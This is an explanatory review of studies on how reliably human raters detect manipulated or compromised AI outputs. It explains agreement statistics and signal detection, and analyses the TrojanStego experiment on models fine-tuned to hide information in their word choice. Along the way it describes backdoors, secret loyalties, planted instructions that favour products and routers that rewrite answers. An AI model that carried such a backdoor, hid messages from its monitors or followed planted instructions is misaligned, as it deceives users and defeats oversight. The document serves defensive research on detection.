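# How reliably human raters detect manipulated or compromised AI model outputs

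## What a compromised output is and what raters are asked to do

People use large language models, which are computer programs that write text in answer to a request, to draft letters, look things up, compare products and write software. Often the reader is the last check on the output, and that check matters most when somebody has tampered with the model or its answer. To find out how well it works, researchers show raters (paid annotators, expert reviewers or ordinary volunteers) a set of outputs, some of them from a tampered source, and count what the raters notice. The published figures vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Some measure how often raters agree with one another, some how often they are right overall, and some what share of the tampered outputs they catch. The studies also differ in the kind of tampering used and the task given to raters, so a figure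 means little without those details.

### How a model writes, and where interference enters

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numerical strengths of the connections in a neural network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers set them in stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and the training procedure adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. In post-training, developers refine the result, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. The basic training task for a text model is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. To write, the finished model computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

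Each pick depends on the model's weights and on all the text before it, not only the user's question. The company running the service usually starts that text with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users do not normally see. Other software may add web pages, emails, files or notes saved from earlier conversations. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that models receive data and instructions through the same channel, so a sentence in a document can act as a command.

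An attacker can interfere at any of these points. Someone who controls part of the training data, or can adjust the weights directly, can change the model itself. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. In their account, subversion includes a general ideological bias, a backdoor (bad behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger) and a secret loyalty, where the model would pursue someone's interests across many situations without any trigger. They think sophisticated secret loyalties could appear in the near future.

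Hidden instructions can compromise a model's output without changing its weights. Microsoft (2026) identified 31 companies in 14 industries that had planted instructions meant to make AI assistants favour their products in later answers. An answer can also be altered after the model generates it. Many programs reach a model through a router, an intermediary service that relays requests to the model and returns its answers. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites Liu and colleagues, who found malicious routers in use, and Luo and colleagues, who showed that an intermediary can rewrite a sound answer before anything acts on it.

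### Compromised and clean

A compromised output is a response that someone altered after the model generated it, or a response from a model that someone altered or instructed to serve a party other than its user. A clean output is a response from the same kind of model without such interference. Both terms describe how a response was produced, not how good it is. A clean output may still contain spelling mistakes, invented references or wrong dates, and a good answer from an altered model still counts as compromised.

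Security writers use similar definitions. NIST calls it an integrity violation when an attacker forces a system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and to produce output that suits the attacker. For Banerjee and Aarne, a system has integrity if it is free of "secret or unauthorized modifications". The word "secret" matters in borderline cases. For example, few people would say that a shop's assistant had been tampered with if it openly recommended the shop's own stock. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without operators, auditors or users knowing of the loyalty. The same paper mentions a deployed model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Whether its answers were compromised depends on who wanted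 that behaviour and who knew about it, and a reader could not learn either from the answers. Experiments mostly avoid this difficulty because the experimenters do the tampering themselves and know which outputs are compromised.

### What there is for a reader to see

Where the manipulation happened matters less to a rater than its visible effect on the output. An altered model and a dishonest intermediary can both produce the same false date. The examples below are invented.

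| Trace | Example | What a rater would need to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Surface marks | "The museum opens at nine and closses at five." | Attentive reading |
| False content | A fluent answer gives the last train as 23:40. It leaves at 22:40. | The timetable |
| A slant toward someone's interest | Asked to compare three accounting programs, an assistant lists real drawbacks for two and none for the third, whose maker arranged the omission. | Knowledge of the products, or a comparison from another source |
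| Harmful code | A script tidies a folder of photographs as requested and also sends the user's contacts to a stranger. | The skill to read the code, or a safe place to run it |
| No readable trace | A model altered to misbehave only in rare circumstances gives a sound recipe for lentil soup. | Evidence from outside the text |

The outputs in the last row limit how many compromised outputs raters can detect by reading. If a backdoored model behaves normally until its trigger appears, nearly everything it writes falls in that row. A rater who passes the soup recipe has made an error by the definition but has overlooked nothing in the text. A low detection rate (the share of compromised outputs that raters flag) can therefore mean either that raters were careless or that there was little to find. Some cases fall between the first row and the last. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through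 Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reproduces the guidance for a study in which raters looked for compromised models. The guidance told them to expect unusual word choices, less natural prose and "subtle patterns in word choice or sentence structure" in responses that would otherwise answer the prompt properly. A program that counts words over thousands of responses may easily detect such patterns even if they are invisible in any single response.

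### How studies put the question

Raters who know about tampering read differently from people doing an ordinary task. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (2025), Tonni, Faustini and Dras told crowdworkers that a computer had altered some of the sentences they would see. The crowdworkers scored each sentence from 1 (very confident that a human wrote it, with no alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). This design measures what people can notice when they look for alterations, but the sentences came from film reviews written by people, so the study bears only indirectly on model outputs. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues gave 303 participants ordinary tasks, such as choosing a candidate from a set of CVs, and an assistant that the experimenters had compromised. Participants saw some form of safety notice but weren't told that the study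 was about deception. Afterwards, the experimenters asked them a neutral question about whether anything had seemed unusual. This design comes closer to measuring what people notice at work.

The two designs also measure success differently. Li and colleagues counted a participant as having perceived a risk if they answered "Yes" or "Unsure" to the neutral question, and as having identified it only if they correctly described what had gone wrong. In an experiment that warns participants, flagging an output without explaining why resembles the first, looser standard.

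Then there is the matter of how many texts a rater sees at once. In a single judgement the rater reads one output and decides whether it is compromised. In a paired judgement the rater reads two, knows that one of them is compromised, and picks it. The guidance in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* covers both forms, with the pairs made up of two responses to the same prompt. Pairs spare the rater the awkward decision about how odd is odd enough, since it suffices to find one response odder than the other. They also fix the score for pure guessing at half. What they cannot show is how readily people would accuse a clean output when nothing obliges them to accuse anything, because every wrong pick is a miss and a false alarm at once. Someone using an assistant normally has one answer and no guarantee either way, which is the situation of the single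 judgement. (A pair can also mean an original beside its altered version. Tonni and colleagues note that with text this usually makes the difference obvious, which is why they studied suspicion of sentences seen alone.)

"Expert rater" in a paper's summary may refer to someone who knows the subject matter or someone who knows how AI assistants go wrong. A programmer knows what good code looks like but may know nothing about how assistants go wrong. In the study by Li and colleagues, technical professionals noticed the interference no more often than other users did.

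Studies also vary in what raters may consult. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for people checking AI-generated answers: the source document, passages a search tool had picked from it, and explanations written by a language model. The passages and the explanations both made checking faster, but the explanations also made people rely more on the generated answers and catch fewer of the wrong ones. Results therefore depend on what raters check against, as well as on whether they can check at all. When raters review code, the equivalent aid is permission to run it. When an answer is slanted but made up of true statements, a fact check may only reassure them.

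### Three tasks that look alike

Much of the research cited on this subject tested something else. In some studies, raters try to tell compromised model output from clean output. In others, they judge whether an answer is right or wrong, or whether a person or a machine wrote the text. If a model asked about a medicine names a nonexistent side effect through ordinary error, its answer is wrong but clean. If it leaves out a real side effect because the manufacturer planted an instruction, the answer is compromised, even though every statement in it may be true. Both answers are machine-written, so identifying machine-written text would not distinguish them.

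The clearest evidence that raters' accuracy depends on which question they are asked comes from experiments that put two such questions to the same people. In *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 504 participants rated news fragments on one scale for origin (human or machine) and another for truth. Language models, mainly from 2023 and 2024, wrote most of the fragments. Participants correctly judged the origin of 58.4% of the AI-written fragments and the truth of 68.1% of the fake ones. Over a long session, their accuracy on fake news fell from 71.2% to 60.9%, while their accuracy on origin stayed near 56%. The two judgements were also linked. Participants recognised 58.6% of the AI-written fakes as machine-written but only 44.6% of the AI-written true stories, perhaps because some of them took falsehood as a sign of machine authorship.

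The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. Loth and colleagues call the decline over time exploratory, and when they split the origin judgements at the median response time, the scores for the two halves are 47.8% and 56.4%, which average to about 52%. Their companion paper, *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), found no reliable difference between the origin scores people gave to human and machine text. However, it cites the same archived dataset, so it adds little independent confirmation. Its counts also cannot all be right, because 1,054 participants who each rated at least five fragments would have produced over 5,000 judgements, and the paper reports 2,318.

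Older work by another group found something similar. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* summarises an experiment in which Spitale and colleagues showed tweets to 697 people. Participants were good at recognising false tweets, scoring 0.92 when a person had written them and 0.89 when GPT-3 had, but they could not tell which tweets came from GPT-3. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) gave each of 99 students one of three AI-written dialogues about exercise and mental health. Students who scored higher on intellectual humility, the readiness to admit the limits of one's knowledge, found the two pseudoscientific dialogues less credible (correlations of −0.39 and −0.46). Humility did not predict whether they recognised AI as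 the source. With 33 students per dialogue, this study is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the other findings.

Raters in these experiments were never asked whether anyone had tampered with the model, so the case for treating that as a separate task rests on reasoning rather than on their results. Stock phrasing or an over-tidy structure may help raters tell machine text from human text, but compromised and clean models both write machine prose, and both may show those features. Factual accuracy is weak evidence either way, because clean models make mistakes and a slanted answer can be accurate throughout.

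When false content is the only trace of a compromise, a rater who misses the falsehood has no grounds for suspicion, so the rate at which people spot errors roughly caps the rate at which they could catch such outputs other than by luck. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested seven models on five benchmarks and found that the gains in accuracy from scaling and post-training did not make wrong answers easier to recognise from the models' justifications, and sometimes made it harder. Rewording the justifications did not help either. Most of that evidence comes from language models standing in for human raters, with a small human study as a check. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), human evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, all of which a false answer can have.

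It is harder to borrow even a rough number from the human-or-machine task, because its results disagree. In *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025), raters were often close to guessing, and their agreement beyond chance was only 0.06 to 0.10 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters looking for survey answers that participants had got from a chatbot reached 0.718 on a comparable scale, and 80% of the participants they suspected were also flagged by the study's separate heuristics for AI use. The paper's explanation is that the participants using chatbots were mostly not trying to hide it, which is usually not true of people who tamper with a model.

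## What agreement, accuracy and detection rates each measure

The agreement scores at the end of the last section measure how closely raters agreed with one another, not how many machine-written texts they found. Measuring detection requires comparing the raters' labels with a record of which texts came from a machine. For compromised outputs, it likewise requires a record of which outputs were compromised.

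### Four counts and the rates built from them

In a single judgement the output is compromised or clean, and the rater flags it or clears it. There are four possible results.

| | Rater flags it | Rater clears it |
|---|---|---|
| Output is compromised | Hit | Miss |
| Output is clean | False alarm | Correct clearance |

All the usual rates come from counting these:

- detection rate = hits / (hits + misses)
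- clearance rate = correct clearances / (correct clearances + false alarms)
- false alarm rate = 1 − clearance rate
- overall accuracy = (hits + correct clearances) / all outputs
- share of flags that are right = hits / (hits + false alarms)

The detection rate uses only the top row of the table and the clearance rate only the bottom row. If raters go on judging in the same way, neither changes when a set contains more or fewer compromised outputs. The last two rates mix the rows, so they depend on the base rate, the share of outputs that are in fact compromised. For overall accuracy the dependence is simple:

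overall accuracy = base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × clearance rate

Suppose a rater with a detection rate of 61% and a clearance rate of 97% reads 1,000 outputs, half of them compromised. The two rates come from an experiment that the next section describes, but the numbers that follow are illustrative calculations, not results of that experiment. The rater catches 305 of the 500 compromised outputs, misses 195 and wrongly flags 15 clean ones. Overall accuracy is 79%, and 95% of the flags are right.

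If only 10 of the 1,000 outputs are compromised, the same rater catches about 6 of them and wrongly flags about 30 of the 990 clean ones. Overall accuracy rises to about 97%, but only about 17% of the flags are correct. Someone who called every output clean without reading any would be 99% accurate.

The detection rate also can't be calculated from overall accuracy alone. In the half-and-half set, a score of 79% could equally come from a rater who catches 97% of the compromised outputs and clears 61% of the clean ones. In the set with 10 compromised outputs, the rater's 96.6% could come from someone who catches all ten and clears 96.6% of the clean outputs, or from someone who catches none and clears 97.6%.

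A user who has read an answer and found nothing wrong may care about a different measure, the chance that the answer is compromised anyway. With a base rate of 1%, this rater clears about 964 outputs, of which about 4 are compromised. Reading has lowered the risk from 1 in 100 to roughly 1 in 250. The remaining risk is low mostly because the base rate is low.

### Agreement, with and without a correction for chance

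Raw agreement is the share of outputs that two raters label alike. Some of it comes cheaply. Two people who each flag 10% of outputs at random will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Here Po is raw agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. If one rater flags a share p₁ of the outputs and the other a share p₂, Pe = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level expected by chance, and negative for agreement below that level.

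Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, sets out the calculation. Po is the share of rater pairs who gave an output the same label, averaged over all outputs. When five raters split four to one, for example, 6 of the 10 possible pairs agree. Chance agreement is Pe = p² + (1 − p)², where p is the pooled share of flags. Papers often describe the result using Landis and Koch's labels, such as "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that their cut-offs were arbitrary.

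A third measure looks only at the flagged class:

agreement on the flagged class = 2 × outputs both raters flag / (flags by rater 1 + flags by rater 2)

If the two raters flag equally often, this is the chance that an output flagged by one was also flagged by the other. *ClimateCheck 2026* (2026) reports it for rare labels in a dataset of climate claims. It resembles a detection rate in which the second rater stands in for the truth. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specificComments in Human Experiments* (2026) points out that raw agreement is identical to accuracy if one annotator counts as the ground truth, and that kappa is then identical to chance-corrected accuracy. But the second rater is a poor substitute for the truth if both raters have the same blind spots.

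Two raters might review the same 100 compromised and 100 clean outputs, and both flag only the 20 compromised outputs that contain misspellings. They would agree on every output, so raw agreement would be 100% and kappa would be 1, but their detection rate would be 20%.

Real raters also agree on wrong labels. In *How Are Citations Wrong* (2026), two annotators classified misrepresented citations and reached a kappa of 0.763 on one portion of the dataset. An expert who then checked the labels they had agreed on confirmed only 83.3% of them. (The portion had just 15 items, and in the other portion the expert confirmed every label.)

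Shared instructions can produce agreement too. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, had native speakers of eleven languages read incorrect mathematical solutions by language models and say whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped it. Two rounds of human raters reached a kappa of 0.659 with each other, but neither exceeded 0.094 with the language model that had originally labelled the solutions. When Beesetty gave that model the human raters' instructions word for word, its kappa with the second round rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the items where it gave a definite label. People who read the same guidance may agree because they apply the same definition, even if it picks out the wrong cases. In a detection study, guidance to look for odd word choices could make raters agree on which outputs are oddly worded, whether or not those outputs are compromised.

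Disagreement between two raters limits how accurate they can be. When they give an output different labels, at least one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. Two raters who agree on 73% of outputs can therefore average at most 86.5% accuracy. High agreement doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because both raters can give the same wrong label.

### The kappa paradox

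Suppose two raters each have the 61% detection rate and 97% clearance rate from the example, and that their errors are independent: knowing that one rater missed a compromised output says nothing about whether the other did. Writing B for the base rate, D for the detection rate and C for the clearance rate, each rater flags a share p = BD + (1 − B)(1 − C) of the outputs. Then:

raw agreement = B[D² + (1 − D)²] + (1 − B)[C² + (1 − C)²]

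κ = B(1 − B)(D + C − 1)² / [p(1 − p)]

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Overall accuracy | 79% | 93% | 97% |
| Share of flags that are right | 95% | 69% | 17% |
| Raw agreement | 73% | 90% | 94% |
| Kappa | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Agreement on the flagged class | 58% | 43% | 13% |
| Gwet's AC1 (explained below) | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

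The raters are equally good in every column. As the base rate falls from 50% to 1%, raw agreement rises from 73% to 94% while kappa falls from 0.39 to 0.10. Nearly all of the fall in kappa occurs below a base rate of 10%. At 1%, chance agreement is 0.931, which leaves little room for agreement above chance. Most flags at that rate are false alarms, and independent raters seldom raise false alarms on the same output.

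Feinstein and Cicchetti described this pattern in 1990. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, illustrate it with two sets of 100 cases, each with 85% agreement between two raters. In one set, the raters use both labels about equally and kappa is 0.70. In the other, one rater says "yes" to 85 cases and the other to 90, and kappa is 0.32. Feinstein and Cicchetti also noticed a second paradox, that kappa can be higher when raters differ more in how often they use each label. When two raters agree on 60 of 100 cases, kappa is 0.13 if they say "yes" to 60 and 70 cases, and 0.26 if they say "yes" to 60 and 30.

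Gwet traces the first paradox to how kappa estimates chance agreement. In a simplified model where each rater is equally good at recognising both classes, raw agreement does not depend on the base rate, yet kappa goes to zero as the base rate approaches 0 or 1. Gwet argues that chance agreement arises only when at least one rater is guessing, and that there is probably little guessing when nearly every item gets the same label. His alternative, AC1, keeps the form of kappa but sets Pe = 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 0.5, where p is the average share of items the two raters flag. In his example, two raters agree on 118 of 125 cases (94%), and Fleiss' version of kappa is −0.03, while AC1 is 0.94. Another alternative, the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), is 2Po − 1.

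The paradox appears regularly in current AI research. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts reviewed labels that a language model had assigned to records of AI agents doing research. They agreed with one another 92.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.067. The paper attributes the low kappa to the large share of correct labels, and also reports PABAK as a more informative figure. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) suggest that AC1 might always be appropriate. They had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials. The evaluators' raw agreement on whether a trial had randomised individuals or communities was 84%, with a kappa of 0.04 and an AC1 of 0.88.

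For detecting rare compromised outputs, though, the low kappa is often the more useful warning. In the trial example, one evaluator put four trials in the rare "community" category, another put six, and the third put none, yet AC1 was 0.88. *Reliability and measurement error*, a textbook chapter, gives a more extreme example, in which two radiologists read the same 200 X-rays and each call five abnormal, with no overlap. Raw agreement is 95% and kappa is −0.03, while AC1 and the B-statistic, the measure Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend, are both 0.95.

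Some algebra shows why kappa does better here. When two raters flag the same share p of outputs,

κ = (agreement on the flagged class − p) / (1 − p)

So if flags are rare, kappa is close to the agreement on the flagged class. For the experts' 92.6% agreement and kappa of 0.067, the formula implies that when one expert called a label wrong, another did so only about one time in ten, assuming they objected to labels about equally often. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) interprets a similar result this way. Three language models almost always gave the same answer in one category because the answer was nearly always "False", and the paper takes the low kappa as a sign that they did not agree on which items to mark.

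Gwet's complaint still applies when comparing studies. A kappa of 0.39 in one experiment and 0.10 in another could come from equally able raters working at different base rates. Replacing kappa with AC1 does not solve this, since in the table AC1 rises from 0.53 to 0.93 for the same two raters. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also warns against applying Landis and Koch's scale of verbal labels to AC1. None of these coefficients gives the detection rate.

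### Combining several raters

Studies often have several people label each output and then report the majority verdict. If each of three independent raters catches a share D of the compromised outputs, the panel catches:

by majority: D²(3 − 2D)

if one flag suffices: 1 − (1 − D)³

The same formulas give the panel's false alarm rate if the individual false alarm rate replaces D. Suppose each rater catches 40% of compromised outputs and wrongly flags 3% of clean ones.

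| Rule | Detection rate | False alarm rate | In 1,000 outputs with 10 compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater alone | 40% | 3% | 4 caught, 30 false alarms |
| Majority of three | 35% | 0.3% | 3 or 4 caught, 3 false alarms |
| Any one of three | 78% | 8.7% | 8 caught, 86 false alarms |

Majority voting raises the detection rate only when each rater catches more than half of the compromised outputs, so here it lowers the rate. Adding raters would lower it further, to 32% for a majority of five. With raters who each catch 61%, as in the earlier example, a majority of three would catch 66%. In both cases, a majority vote reduces false alarms, so its flags are much more likely to be right. If one rater's flag is enough, the group catches twice as many compromised outputs as a single rater does, but someone then has to check nearly a hundred flagged outputs to find the eight that are compromised.

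Raters probably don't detect compromised outputs independently, however, because some outputs are harder than others for everyone. Suppose half the compromised outputs contain a misspelling that each rater has an 80% chance of noticing, and the other half contain no visible sign of compromise. Each rater still catches 40% overall, but the panel now catches 50% instead of 78% under the one-flag rule, and 45% instead of 35% under the majority rule. Adding more raters could not raise either figure above 50%. A study that calculates a panel's detection rate from individual raters' rates by assuming independence may therefore greatly overestimate how much the one-flag rule would catch.

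A majority label can also hide disagreement that matters. In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) had five language models sort malicious requests into those that asked for working code and those that asked for information. In one set of 160 requests, the majority label was always "code", but the models split four to one on 60 of them. Mean agreement was 0.85, and Fleiss' kappa was −0.08. Young and Moody treat the kappa as uninformative here and recommend reporting raw agreement beside it, which is reasonable for their purpose. If the task were to find compromised outputs, the 60 split votes would be the first place to look, but a dataset that kept only the majority labels would not include them.

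### Discriminability and the flagging threshold

One rater may have a higher detection rate than another because they see more, or merely because they are quicker to accuse. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates these. It assumes that every output arouses some amount of suspicion in the rater. Suspicion varies from one output to the next along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve for clean outputs centres on 0 and the curve for compromised outputs centres on d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), so d′ measures how far apart the two classes are for this rater. The rater flags any output whose suspicion exceeds a threshold k. It follows that:

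clearance rate = Φ(k)

detection rate = Φ(d′ − k)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With z for the reverse operation, which turns a share back into a position on the curve, a study can recover both quantities from its results:

k = z(clearance rate)

d′ = z(detection rate) + z(clearance rate)

For the rater in the example, z(0.97) is 1.88 and z(0.61) is 0.28, which gives a flagging threshold of 1.88 and a d′ of 2.16. The threshold is well above the midpoint between the two curves, 1.08, so this rater flags an output only when strongly suspicious. Lowering the threshold would not improve the rater's ability to tell the classes apart. At 1.28, they would flag 10% of clean outputs instead of 3% and catch 81% of compromised ones instead of 61%. At the midpoint, they would classify 86% of each class correctly.

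This matters for how experimenters reward raters. The threshold that gives the highest overall accuracy is

k = d′/2 + ln[(1 − B) / B] / d′

where B is again the base rate and ln is the natural logarithm. At a base rate of 50% the second term vanishes and the best threshold is the midpoint. At 1% it is about 3.2, and a rater with a d′ of 2.16 who used it would catch only about 15% of compromised outputs. Paying people for correct answers in a realistic set would, on this model, teach them to let most tampering through. If missing a compromised output is worse than raising a false alarm, the threshold should come down. Counting one miss as equal to R false alarms replaces the logarithm with ln[(1 − B) / (B × R)]. With R at 99 and a base rate of 1%, the best threshold is back at the midpoint.

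In a paired judgement only the difference in suspicion between the two outputs matters, not the threshold. The difference between two independent bell-curve values has a standard deviation of √2, so:

share of pairs judged correctly = Φ(d′ / √2)

d′ = √2 × z(share of pairs judged correctly)

The rater with a d′ of 2.16, who catches 61% of compromised outputs in single judgements, would choose correctly in about 94% of pairs. Someone who is right in 61% of pairs has a d′ of only about 0.39. If they flagged just 3% of clean outputs when reading one at a time, they would catch about 7% of the compromised ones. A paired score and a detection rate therefore cannot share a column in a comparison, even when both are 61%.

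The formulas assume that the two bell curves have the same shape, and often they won't. In the earlier case where half the compromised outputs contained nothing to notice, the suspicion levels for those outputs would form two clusters. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) provides a check on the assumption, though with a language model as the rater. The model scored medical answers for signs that misleading context had steered them. Linzmayer and Elhadad measured the chance that a steered answer would score higher than a clean one, which is equivalent to a paired score, and the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate of 5%.

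The rating model's detection rate on one set of reasoning traces rose from 18% to 41% when it was given a description of what steered reasoning looks like. The paired measure stayed within 0.03 of roughly 0.75. By the formulas above, even a paired score of 0.78, the top of that range, would allow a detection rate of only about 29%. A lower threshold cannot explain the gain, since the false alarm rate was the same before and after. The description apparently helped with the most suspicious answers without making the rest easier to tell apart, and no single value of d′ can represent that pattern. To find out whether human raters behave similarly, experimenters can ask for a confidence score with every label, then calculate the detection rate at several thresholds.

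### What a study has to report

Studies should report at least the four counts, which let a reader recalculate every rate in this section for any base rate. The counts also show where disagreements occur, as in Linzmayer and Elhadad's check of another language model, which judged whether texts mentioned the misleading cue. They report 97% raw agreement with a human annotator, a kappa of 0.94 and an AC1 of 0.94, along with the full tables. The tables show that all three disagreements involved one of the two kinds of cue, where the model recognised only 11 of the 14 texts that the human judged not to mention it.

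A study that reports counts should also report what share of the outputs was compromised and what raters were told about that share, since raters who expect frequent tampering may well flag outputs on weaker evidence. It should report whether raters judged outputs singly or in pairs, and how the researchers knew which outputs were compromised. If it pooled several people's labels, it should include the pooling rule and the individual labels. Results for different kinds of tampering belong in separate tables, because an average over obvious misspellings and undetectable changes doesn't show how well raters detect either kind.

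The number of outputs in each row matters more than the total. If a study has 1,000 outputs and only 10 are compromised, its detection rate is based on those 10. If raters catch 6 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 83%. If they catch 61 out of 100, it runs from about 51% to 70%. These intervals assume independent judgements, so they are too narrow if a few people judged many outputs each or many people judged the same few.

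The clearance rate needs equal care because, when tampering is rare, small errors in it greatly change the share of flags that are correct. If raters wrongly flag 3 of 100 clean outputs, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 8.5%. If 1% of outputs are tampered with and raters detect 61% of those, about 38% of flags would be correct at the lower false alarm rate and about 7% at the higher one.

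## Experiments in which raters know that some outputs are compromised

The 61% detection rate and 97% clearance rate in the worked examples come from a panel of three raters who knew they were looking for tampering. In *TrojanStego*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) several open language models to hide information in their choice of words, then asked people to tell the altered models' answers from ordinary ones. Few experiments test detection so directly. The raters read real model outputs, and the experimenters knew which were compromised.

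Meier and colleagues reported only overall accuracy in the first version of their paper. The revised version, reprinted in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, adds the detection and clearance rates for single judgements. These rates considerably change the interpretation of the results.

### The raters and their instructions

The six raters were all employees of the research group behind the paper. They had advanced English and academic experience in language technology or linguistics, so they were probably better able than most readers to notice odd wording. Three judged pairs of outputs and three judged single outputs. For each altered model, the first group apparently saw 100 pairs and the second saw 200 single outputs, 100 compromised and 100 clean. The prompts were mostly everyday questions.

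Both groups knew that the study was about compromised models, and both had the guidance described earlier about unusual word choices and less natural prose. Meier and colleagues also warned the raters of single outputs that the share of compromised responses could be "any value from 0% to 100%" and that they should not assume it was half. They told both groups to ignore stray line-break codes and lists that broke off early, because any of the models might produce them, and not to overthink their choices. The guidelines included no example of a compromised answer.

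The published figures are majority verdicts. If two of the three raters flagged an output, it counted as flagged.

### What the 79% contains

For the altered version of Llama 8B, a small open model from Meta, the panel was right about 91% of pairs and 79% of single outputs. The second figure combines two very different rates:

| | Panel flags it | Panel clears it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 compromised outputs | 61 | 39 |
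| 100 clean outputs | 3 | 97 |

The main text of the revised version gives the detection rate as 63%, while a table in the appendix gives 61%. The table is almost certainly right. With equal numbers of compromised and clean outputs, 61% and 97% average to the reported accuracy of 79%, whereas 63% and 97% would average to 80%. The table lists 63% for a different model, whose reported accuracy is 80%, so the number in the text looks like a copying error.

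Meier and colleagues write in their abstract that the altered models "can evade human detection". The detection rate makes this claim more reasonable, since the panel missed 39 of 100 compromised outputs even though it was looking for them. The first version of the paper gave only the accuracies of 79% and 91%, which make the claim seem strange. The panel still caught most of the compromised outputs and very rarely flagged a clean one.

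Someone who keeps using the same altered model also has more than one chance to notice. If the panel's judgements of different outputs were independent, it would flag at least one of three answers 94% of the time for the altered model and 9% of the time for a clean one. Independence is a generous assumption, and few users read as carefully as the panel. Meier and colleagues think a user who noticed an anomaly in practice would blame the model's general quality rather than suspect a hidden message. That seems plausible, but their experiment could not test it because every rater had been warned.

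They report neither raw agreement nor kappa between raters for either task. The 39 misses could therefore be outputs that all three raters cleared, or many of them could be outputs that one rater flagged and the other two outvoted. If the three raters always gave the same label, each caught 61% of the compromised outputs and wrongly flagged 3% of the clean ones, and accepting a single flag as enough would not change the results. If their errors were independent, the majority formula from the last section implies that each rater caught about 57% of the compromised outputs and wrongly flagged about 10% of the clean ones. Accepting a single flag would then catch about 92% of compromised outputs and wrongly flag 28% of clean ones. The published figures fit both cases, and only the individual labels could show which is closer to the truth.

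### Are pairs easier?

Raters were right more often when they saw a compromised output beside a clean one (91% against 79%), but this does not show that they could tell the two kinds of output apart any better. A rater comparing a pair does not need a threshold for flagging an output, and has two texts to go on instead of one.

Raters with the d′ calculated in the last section, about 2.2, should choose correctly in about 94% of pairs. The raters who judged pairs chose correctly in 91%, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.9. By this measure they were no better at telling the outputs apart, and perhaps slightly worse.

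The shortfall is too small to mean much. With 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval around 91% runs from about 84% to 95%. The estimate from single judgements is even less precise because it depends heavily on three false alarms. Its d′ could plausibly be between 1.6 and 2.7, which would predict 87% to 97% accuracy on pairs.

The gap in accuracy can then be split into its parts.

| Task and threshold | Compromised outputs caught | Overall accuracy |
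|---|---|---|
| Single outputs, the panel's actual threshold | 61% | 79% |
| Single outputs, threshold at the midpoint (calculated) | 86% | 86% |
| Pairs (calculated from the single judgements) | – | 94% |
| Pairs (observed) | – | 91% |

Moving the threshold to the midpoint would raise accuracy on single outputs by about 7 points. The second text accounts for the other 8 points of the predicted gap. Moving the threshold would affect the detection rate far more, raising the share of compromised outputs caught from 61% to 86%, but it would also raise the share of clean outputs wrongly flagged from 3% to 14%.

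The panel's cautious threshold of 1.88 would give the best overall accuracy if only about 15% of the outputs were compromised. If half were compromised, it would be the best threshold for someone who considered a false alarm between five and six times as bad as a miss. The instructions gave raters no reason to assume either that rate or that weighting of errors.

One weakness of this analysis is that it treats a voted label as if a single rater had produced it. As a check, the calculation can start from the independent raters described above, who each catch 57% and wrongly flag 10%. Their individual d′ is about 1.45, which predicts 85% correct in pairs for one rater and 94% for the panel after a majority vote. The prediction for pairs is therefore unchanged, but the individual raters in this scenario are less cautious, with a threshold that would suit a base rate of about 31% rather than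 15%. Part of the panel's apparent reluctance to flag could therefore come from the voting rule.

The two tasks also had different raters. With three raters in each group, one unusually sharp or careless person could move the result by several points, which would be indistinguishable from an effect of the task. A better design would give the same raters both tasks, with different outputs in each.

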